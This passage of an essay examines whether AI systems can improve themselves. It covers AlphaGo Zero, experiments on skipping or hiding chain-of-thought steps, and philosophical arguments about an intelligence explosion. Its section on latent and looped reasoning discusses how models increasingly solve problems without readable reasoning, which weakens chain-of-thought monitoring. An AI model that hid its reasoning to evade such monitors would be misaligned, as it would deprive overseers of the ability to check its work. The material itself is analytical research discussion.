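Amortisation is useful when the same kind of problem keeps coming up. In statistics and brain science, amortised inference means learning to go straight from evidence to a probable cause, without weighing all the possible causes each time. A network can learn this from many examples of causes and the evidence they produce. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) suggests that people do something similar because reasoning is slow.

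Imagine a doctor who has to decide which of two illnesses a patient has. Illness A accounts for 90 percent of cases and causes a rash in 20 percent of them. Illness B accounts for the other 10 percent and causes a rash in 90 percent. Among patients with a rash, A is twice as common as B (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). After enough patients, the doctor thinks of A without doing the calculation. If an outbreak then raises B's share to half of all cases, B becomes four and a half times as likely as A in a patient with a rash. Someone who does the calculation will notice the change at once, but the doctor will still think of A out of habit.

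The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed extending the loop to questions that have no fixed rules. In iterated amplification and distillation, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. This amplification step plays the same role as tree search in AlphaGo Zero. The distillation step then trains a new model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new model and can take on harder questions. Christiano hoped this would let people train systems on tasks too difficult for them to judge directly.

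The proposal depends on breaking up hard questions and keeping errors from building up. Suppose a model gets 98 percent of simple questions right, and a harder question needs ten correct answers. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the combined answer is right 82 percent of the time. A new model that copies these answers perfectly is also right 82 percent of the time, and combining ten of its answers in the next round gives a correct result only 13 percent of the time. The method therefore needs a way to find mistakes in every round, such as asking the same question in several ways.

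### Why the loops levelled off

AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human at Go, but its progress slowed. DeepMind's (2017) graph of its 40-day run climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The Hex program was still improving when its developers stopped, so its results don't show where the method would have levelled off.

One reason for the slowdown is that only the network improves. The search formula, the training procedure and the network's size stay as engineers set them, and a stronger network doesn't play its practice games any faster. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of two changes that people made from outside the loop. A newer type of network raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more.

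AI research consists largely of such changes, so a system that did the research itself would partly escape this limit. It would then run into Soar's wandering bottleneck. If a new model takes one month to design and three months to train, making the design step instant shortens the project by only a quarter.

The gap between AlphaGo Zero's network and its search suggests another limit. After 40 days, the search was still finding much better moves than the network alone, so there was still more for the network to learn. But a network of that size probably could not learn to produce, without searching, everything that the search could work out. The same limit would apply to AI research, although researchers can build larger networks if they can afford them.

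The game also sets a ceiling, since nobody can play better than perfectly. AI research has no obvious equivalent. Any test has a maximum score, but a laboratory can replace a test its models have mastered with a harder one.

Having a fixed game made things much easier for AlphaGo Zero. It could use the rules to work out exactly what would follow from each move, so it could explore millions of futures in simulation. In 1991, Zito-Wolf complained that PRODIGY needed a complete and correct theory of its subject and could learn only what that theory already implied. That limitation hardly matters in Go, because the rules imply everything there is to know about good play. AI research has no such rules, and people often have to train a model to find out how well a new method works. Genewein and colleagues think that AI developers may be able to make up for a shortage of good training data by letting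 models learn from their own activity in simulations and in the real world, but real-world experience takes time to collect.

Errors can pass from the search into the fast judgement, and then misdirect the next search. If the network gives a good move a very low probability, the search hardly tries it, and training then keeps that probability low. AlphaGo Zero's designers guarded against this by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25 percent, into the network's probabilities for the first move of each search, so that the search might try any move. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiment, the error was in the labels, which recorded every forced win as 100 percent, whether it took three moves or five. The network therefore couldn't distinguish faster wins from slower ones, and sometimes switched between plans until it drew or even lost a winning position. The same thing could happen in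 AI research if a model learned from the conclusions of earlier models, especially if they all tended to miss the same things.

AlphaGo Zero could recover from many of its errors because every game ended with a definite winner. A new network also had to win more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best network before it could produce training games. A network no better than the current best would pass by luck only about one time in fifty. Playing a test game of Go takes little compute, but if each test meant training a large model, 400 of them would cost far more than any laboratory could pay for a single decision. Some research results are easy to check, such as whether a change makes a program run faster. It is much harder to tell whether a training method that works on small models will still help at a hundred times the scale, because a trial at that size may use up much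 of the compute the method was supposed to save.

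## Do stronger language models need fewer written steps?

Researchers can use language models to test the idea that intelligence is the ability to skip steps. They can let a model write a chain of thought before it answers, tell it to answer immediately, or train it to answer without one. If the idea is right, a stronger model should need fewer written steps than a weaker one to solve the same problems.

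### Models improved by writing more

The recent history of language models seems to count against the view that stronger models need fewer written steps. Researchers first got models to write intermediate steps by prompting them to, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) recounts, and got better results still by sampling several chains and taking the most common answer. Developers then trained models to reason at length. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first results that gave the company confidence in this method to mid-2023. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that longer, trained chains improved performance in mathematics and programming. Newer models write out steps without being asked, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives this as one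 reason why asking for steps no longer helps as much.

OpenAI has published figures that measure pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the switch to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company took the measurements, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but doubtful.

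How much it helps a model to write out its steps depends heavily on the task. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three small models the same questions twice, once with room for a long chain of thought and once with room for little more than the answer. The questions were school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps each and knowledge questions covering 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

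| Model | Mathematics, answer only | Mathematics, written steps | Knowledge, answer only | Knowledge, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 13.8 | 73.6 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 23.1 | 91.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 39.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

Writing made an enormous difference in mathematics and hardly any in general knowledge, where a model either has the fact or doesn't.

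But the two Qwen models provide some evidence for the step-skipping view. If we assume that a model allowed to write steps solves every problem it could solve without them, the smaller Qwen needed written steps for 75 percent of the mathematics problems it solved, and the larger one for only 57 percent. The larger model is only slightly better when both can write steps, and its advantage is much larger when neither can.

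### Why some steps can't be skipped

Suppose a building has a thousand rooms, each containing a note that names another room. You start in room 1 and follow the notes for 50 moves. If the notes were chosen at random, you can't find the third room until you have read the note in the second. This is repeated application of a function. If f(x) is the room named in room x, you want f(f(f(…f(1)…))), with 50 f's. If every note instead named the room seven further on, you could calculate that you would end in room 351 without reading the notes along the way. Whether the steps are necessary depends on whether the function has a pattern.

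A model that writes out its steps can record each room number as it reaches it, so each forward pass has to look up only one note. But a model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole walk into a single forward pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in the largest models at around 100. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, and the number of layers doesn't increase for harder questions.

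*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can apply a fixed series of functions in one forward pass, such as the second, then the first, then the third. It struggles to do so when each result determines what to do next and when to stop, because the number of steps then varies from problem to problem. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The paper cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out a computation in a given number of steps, an idealised transformer can do the same computation by writing that many intermediate outputs.

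However, a forward pass can follow more than one move per layer. Suppose one layer works out, for every room at once, where two moves lead. The next layer can combine pairs of these results to find where four moves lead, and the sixth can reach 64. This method requires doing the work for a thousand rooms to answer a question about one. A language model also processes its prompt from left to right, so the note it needs may come too late in the text for the method to work.

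Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024 that transformers can't avoid the problem entirely. As Kurtulush summarises their theorem, a transformer with L layers cannot reliably apply a sequence of L functions given in its prompt if

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

Here each layer has H attention heads, which fetch information from elsewhere in the text. Each head works with d numbers of p bits, and n is the length of the prompt. The exponent shrinks so fast as layers are added that the theorem has no practical consequences. For the smaller Qwen, with 28 layers, it applies only to prompts whose length is a number with more than 10<sup>34</sup> digits.

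On the mathematics tests, Kurtulush found that accuracy without written steps fell steadily as the number of dependent steps in a problem rose, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level. We would expect this pattern if models were running out of layers.

Another explanation is that models have had too little practice at combining steps. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that pretraining can teach a model every step of a problem without showing it how the steps fit together, so it fails when it has to answer without writing the steps out. The difference matters for self-improvement because more training can supply the missing practice but can't add layers to the model.

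### Training a model to leave out steps

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) showed that training can teach even a small model to multiply without written steps. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, to multiply by writing out the working. Then they deleted the working a little at a time and kept training the model until it gave only the answer. It got up to 99 percent of products of two nine-digit numbers right. The same model trained only on answers could not get beyond four digits.

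GPT-2 Small can't have memorised the products, because it has little more than 100 million weights and there are about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs of nine-digit numbers. The version that failed had just as many layers, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the failure. The model had to learn the steps before it could learn to do without them. But success at nine digits doesn't show that it has a method that works for numbers of any length.

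Deng and colleagues also tried their method on school mathematics problems, using a larger model, Mistral 7B. The model got 51 percent right without writing any steps, compared with 38 percent after training on answers alone and 68 percent with the steps written out. Removing the steps gradually preserved less than half of the benefit of writing them, possibly because word problems vary more than multiplication does.

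A gentler approach lets the model keep some steps. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Tengxiao Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and Phi-3-mini on three artificial tasks: a simplified form of algebra, addition of long numbers, and tracking direction through a series of turns. They first trained each model on complete solutions, then told it to solve the same problems in fewer steps. They added the shorter solutions that reached the right answer to the training data and repeated the process. The models learned to use fewer steps without losing accuracy. On problems unlike those in training, they did about as well as models trained only on complete solutions, and sometimes better.

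Training a model on its own shorter solutions is a small version of the loop in AlphaGo Zero. It requires a way to check the answers. The researchers also had to push the models to write less, because ordinary training doesn't reward brevity.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Ping Yu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B answer each question several times using a slower reasoning method. They kept the answers on which the attempts agreed and trained the model to give those answers immediately. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, this training raised the accuracy of the model's direct answers from 30 to 98 percent. That was much better than the slow method itself, because discarding inconsistent answers had removed many of its mistakes. The procedure failed on school mathematics, where the distilled model did no better than one that had never seen the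 slow answers.

Distillation worked on tasks that use the same procedure every time, even hard ones like nine-digit multiplication. A word problem requires a new combination of steps, so there is less to store.

### Moving the steps out of sight

Some researchers replace the written steps with internal ones. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes a latent chain of thought as a small number of continuous states that replace written words. The model feeds a long list of numbers back into itself instead of choosing a word, so it can pass on more information at each step.

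Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to reason this way in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model scored 34.1 percent on school mathematics, compared with 42.9 percent when it wrote its steps and 16.5 percent when it answered directly. On a logic task that required planning a route through many connected statements, it scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent with written steps. One likely reason is that a list of numbers can represent several possible routes at once, while a written chain can follow only one.

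Piacente (2026), in *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos*, describes BDH-CQ, a small model built by the company Pathway that reasons without words. It has 150 million weights and repeatedly updates an internal workspace until it produces an answer. It solved 29.5 percent of 400 tasks from the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles, with two attempts at each, at a cost of about 0.07 cents per task. It did well on relatively simple visual transformations, but its results were uneven. The model shows that reasoning doesn't require language, though much larger models do far better on the same kind of puzzle.

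These models still take steps, but they take them silently, like Chloe in the earlier multiplication example.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once in each forward pass, so it can do more computation without writing more. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that a 32-layer model that runs all its layers twice has the same effective depth as a 64-layer model that runs them once. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* compares such designs using a measure that Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2026, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something readable. A 64-layer model that writes 100 words goes through 6,400 layers in sequence. An otherwise identical model that runs every layer twice goes through the same number while writing only 50 words.

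It isn't clear how much looping helps a model that wasn't trained for it. In *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, Digisensus repeated some of the middle layers of two Qwen3.8 models, with 27 billion and 125 billion weights, without retraining them. None of the dozens of settings it tried raised accuracy by more than chance could explain. However, its main test was a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kurtulush's results suggest that extra steps make little difference to questions of that kind, so a different test might have been more likely to show a benefit.

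Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, got a different result by adding a small trained component to a Qwen4 model with 35 billion weights and looping its middle 16 layers. The share of programming problems the model solved rose from 48.3 to 66.7 percent. On the 2025 problems from an American mathematics competition, it scored 90.0 percent, up 3.3 points, while writing 13.9 percent less. That gain is only one more problem out of 30. The reduction in writing is more interesting, because it is what one would expect if hidden steps were replacing written ones.

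### What models can now do without writing

Pretraining barely improved at OpenAI for almost three years, but it has recently improved again, and so has models' ability to answer without written reasoning. Developers track pretraining with perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is typically as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

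OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examined each stage of development and found that a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining do better without written steps, and some changes to the network's design also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) likewise reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

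The step-skipping view predicts these findings. A model that predicts text better has learned more of the regularities that make some steps unnecessary, much as a chess master recognises groups of pieces. But the correlation doesn't show that this is the reason. Models with lower perplexity often differ in other ways too, such as having extra layers or loops, which would let them carry out more steps without writing them down. The comparison between the two Qwen models in Kurtulush's experiment has the same problem, since the larger one has 64 layers and the smaller 28. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-layer Llama model did worse than the smaller Qwen.

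The number of written steps can also depend on a company's decision, so a model might write more than it needs to. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI is limiting its use of looping to keep the written reasoning readable.

### Easier problems and harder ones

Stronger models can need fewer written steps for a given problem and still write more overall, because people give them harder problems. Suppose a weak model can do 10 dependent steps for every line it writes, and a strong one can do 20. On a 200-step problem, the weak model writes 20 lines and the strong one writes 10. If people give the strong model a 2,000-step problem, it writes 100 lines.

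The other reason stronger models write more is that they make fewer mistakes. If each line has a 99 percent chance of being right and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 69 lines comes out right about half the time. With a tenth as many mistakes, or 99.9 percent accuracy per line, the chain can be about ten times as long (693 lines) with the same chance of success. A model that can also notice and correct its mistakes can write even longer chains at those odds.

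Kurtulush's results in programming fit this explanation. Writing out the reasoning first lowered the smaller Qwen's score by 28.7 points but raised the larger one's by 23.2. This test was less clean than the one in mathematics, because it had only 164 problems and even the direct answers were whole pieces of code. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine stronger models that were leading at the time and found that step-by-step work could help on all its chosen tasks, from calendar planning to spatial reasoning.

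OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two models at roughly fixed difficulty, although it measures minutes instead of written steps. On a set of computer-use tasks, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Some of the time saved could come from faster responses rather than shorter reasoning.

More capable models tend to write fewer steps on a given problem, but the hardest problems they can solve take more steps. The step-skipping view concerns only how many steps models write on the same problem. The evidence mostly supports it, though some of the missing steps are only hidden. The view isn't a basis for ranking two models by how much they write in ordinary use. The Russian business magazine Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can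 sometimes match a stronger one with a short chain, but uses more computation to do so.

A model that helps design its successor will mostly work on unsolved problems. Better pretraining and distillation can shorten the routine parts of that work, such as recalling a known method or writing familiar code, so the model can use more of its steps on the new parts.

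## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

A model that skips routine steps can spend more effort on designing its successor, but an intelligence explosion requires such gains to repeat over many generations. Good asserted without argument that they would. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

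### The argument step by step

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. Greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, greater-than-human AI will follow within decades.
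3. If there is greater-than-human AI, superintelligence will follow within decades.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence within a few centuries.

The argument assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A war or a ban could stop them, as could a lack of motivation to create their own replacements. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention was the most likely obstacle. His argument is therefore about what AI systems could do, and he leaves open whether they will do it.

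For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The language models of 2026 may already have made premise 1 true, depending on how one weighs their uneven abilities.

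Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because some methods can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it wouldn't make the children geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately has the same limitation, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Engineers can nearly always improve programs and learning methods, however. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced exactly the highest intelligence that is possible, or that people can build, though a critic could argue that it did.

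### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is the step from AI slightly more intelligent than humans to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Chalmers argues that the first greater-than-human AI will design a better one, which will design a better one still, with each improvement proportionally at least as large as the last. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

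If each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Every machine in the second series still designs a better machine, as Good said it would, so only the proportionality thesis rules out such a small total gain.

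The thesis could be false because intelligence has a ceiling, because gains shrink long before any ceiling, or because more intelligent systems aren't much better at design. Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but it led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

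Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in this example. It comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. It also treats intelligence and design ability as interchangeable, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers. Both criticisms are fair, and one example can't support a claim about every step in a long series.

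Chalmers seems to have known this was the weak point. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, he called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so a defender has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in a way that makes the argument work for AI.

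Another difficulty is that the thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Chalmers accepts this and offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, where a system with more of the ability can build systems with proportionately more of it. It also requires a second ability that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, which reaches any given level once the first is high enough.

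This version is better because people can test programming ability without agreeing on what intelligence is. But the link between the two abilities is then a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Programming ability might explode without any improvement in political judgement. Chalmers thinks the link will often hold indirectly. For instance, a brilliant designer might be able to design a happy system without being happy.

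### Cognitive work reinvested in cognition

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the same problem as one of investment. He asks how much more thinking a mind can do if it uses its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better methods of thought.

To illustrate the possible answers, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons each one produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth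 of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return on each round and the wait before the next one.

If self-improvement had a k below 1, each further gain might take exponentially more computing, and a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would. If k were slightly above 1, AI would speed up economic growth gradually, as earlier technologies did. Yudkowsky expects k to be far above 1 and the delays to be short, because an AI could first improve its software or rent more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

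He takes much of his evidence from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so the later improvements can't have been enormously harder to find than the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky's second argument is based on brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, then when a mutation let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy, evolution would have kept the saving and shrunk the brain. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that better ways of thinking made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that returns were not falling sharply over that period.

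Since then, people have made all their discoveries with much the same brain. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could use its gains to get a larger or faster brain, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

The evolutionary evidence counts against the view that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because humans could not then have got so far ahead of chimpanzees with a brain only four times as large. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above the human level. Yudkowsky admits that he can't derive a figure for the returns from it, and that selection for bigger brains seems to have weakened recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He also notes that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history, so the record on Earth could make the process look easier than it usually is.

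Part of the human advantage may also have been a one-time gain from language, which let people pass on what they learned. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely past the threshold of sharing knowledge, because they still can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, as AI systems could. That is possible, but the argument then no longer rests on the fossil record.

### One breakthrough or thousands of small ones

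In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these ideas with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to continue until it can take over most industries at once. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan could work.

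Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying recursive self-improvement. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about where computing was going, years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He doubted that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would be an exception.

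Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak because a mouse helps programmers edit text but does not change their brains. Kaj Sotala, whose summary of the debate appears in the same book, contrasts this with an AI that discovers a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI uses the old method itself, it can rewrite its own code to use the new one and then work on its next problem with a better memory. Hanson replied that economists already have detailed models of how products improve, and that these can include the parts of a mind. He said that how easily such parts improve, and how much the improvements add, "is exactly the debate we've been having".

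Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than one might expect. Hanson guessed that an economy of simulated human brains could double in size every week to month. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expected the world economy to start doubling every few months or faster at some point in the next few centuries, compared with about every fifteen years now. He rejects what he calls a "local" explosion. In his description, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI software, and its system then improves rapidly. According to Sotala, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

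Hanson's objection therefore weakens Yudkowsky's scenario more than premise 3, which allows decades for the change and doesn't require a single project to bring it about. An economy of AI developers copying one another's small improvements could make the premise true.

The history of language models partly supports both sides, though neither man was picturing such systems in 2008. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, as Hanson would expect. But both models use the transformer, a fairly simple idea that worked extremely well with more compute.

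### When good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad doubts that rapid growth could last, wherever it happened. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. Thorstad stresses that the difficulty lies in the remaining problems themselves, so better researchers wouldn't remove it.

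The transistor example also suggests a reply. Chips kept improving despite the eighteenfold fall in research productivity because companies kept adding money and people. In recursive self-improvement, part of that extra effort comes from the process itself, because each better system, unlike a better drug, is also a better researcher. Progress therefore slows only if the problems get harder faster than the supply of research grows, and Thorstad's figures don't show whether that would happen in AI research. He could fairly answer that having more AI researchers doesn't by itself provide more chips and electricity.

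Thorstad also warns against assuming that a growth trend will continue. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to world population growth implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed long before then, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The warning applies to arguments that give a mechanism for growth as well as to those based only on a trend, since population growth slowed even though more people can have more children.

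His evidence about performance is less convincing. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. The finding is stronger evidence in weather forecasting, where errors are measured in ordinary units such as degrees.

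Thorstad makes a good point that an intelligence explosion is such an unusual claim that it needs very strong evidence, and he thinks nobody has provided it. How unusual the claim is depends on the version. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Premise 3 requires much slower growth. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative figure, reaching it in thirty years takes one doubling every four and a half years. That would still be extraordinary growth to sustain for three decades, but plenty of technologies have improved that fast for that long.

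### Why people haven't made themselves more intelligent

Ted Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) asks why people haven't been able to use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent. This challenges premise 2. If human-level intelligence were enough to design something more intelligent, one might expect the cleverest people to have increased their own intelligence by now, or at least their children's. A writer for the economics website Econlib similarly observes that smarter creatures in general show no clear tendency to become smarter still.

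Average IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. But nobody designed that increase, and as Chalmers notes, at that rate it would take three centuries to gain 90 points.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people can't access the relevant parts of their brains. Nobody can rewire their own neurons, let alone copy their brain, change the copy, compare it with the original and discard it if it is worse. AI developers do this with models all the time. Also, Premise 2 is that whoever builds a human-level AI will soon be able to build a better one by extending the same method, which doesn't require anyone to improve themselves. The best evidence for or against this premise is the record of AI research, where each generation of models has so far led to a better one.

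Chiang's question still exposes a gap in the argument, because being intelligent is different from knowing how intelligence works. A language model can't explain its own weights any more than a person can describe their own neurons. If it helps design a successor, it will mostly have to try things and measure the results, as human researchers do.

### Minds that need a world around them

François Chollet's essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so no mind can raise its own intelligence in isolation. A gifted child who grew up without language, books or other people would not become a scientist. On this view, a better brain adds little unless its surroundings improve too, and those improve only as fast as civilisation does.

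Three of the commentators on Chalmers's paper had raised similar worries, about understanding, embodiment and culture. Chalmers replied that if a body and a culture are essential, engineers can supply them. An AI could control a robot and live among other intelligent systems, or researchers could simulate its physical and cultural environment along with its brain, though this would take more computing power. Language models have already acquired culture without either, by training on a large part of what people have written.

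This answers the claim that self-improvement is impossible, but the improvement would be slower. A robot has to wait for the results of its actions. A simulation can run faster, but a system can learn from it only what its designers put in or what follows from that. Once the improving system includes laboratories, instruments and a community of other minds, it looks much like Hanson's economy of many contributors. Like Salvaggio's objection, Chollet's is strongest against a single isolated program.

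### Ten times faster but no deeper

Some of these disputes are about what will happen and others are about what to call it. To see the difference, suppose a copy of a human-level AI researcher runs ten times as fast as the original, but has the same ideas in the same order and makes the same mistakes.

| Definition of intelligence | Is the faster copy more intelligent? |
|---|---|
| IQ score | Yes on a timed test, no on an untimed one |
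| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No, because every environment waits for its move |
| Efficient optimisation across fields (Yudkowsky) | Yes if the resource is time, no if it is computation |
| Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources (Wang) | Unclear, because it copes better with deadlines but learns no more from what it knows |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | No, because the formula counts information and leaves out time |
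| Skipping steps | No, because it carries out the same steps |
| Intelligence density (Choi) | No, because the same program gives the same outputs |
| Chalmers's argument | No, because he stipulates that speed alone doesn't count |

Under most of the definitions the answer is no, but their supporters would all make the same predictions about what the copy can do. Suppose the original takes 100 days to produce a better training method, 60 of them thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. The copy thinks for 6 days but still waits for 40, so it finishes in 46, held up by the same kind of bottleneck as Soar. The simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* shows the same effect by changing the speed of the tests instead of the thinking. A searcher that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests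 were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, though the problem was also somewhat different.

A "speed explosion" therefore requires the whole cycle to get faster. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, computers double in speed every two years until AI systems take over designing them, and the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. But this assumes that factories speed up along with the designers. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete, and in 2013 he wrote that he expected better methods of thought to matter more than speed, since humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons.

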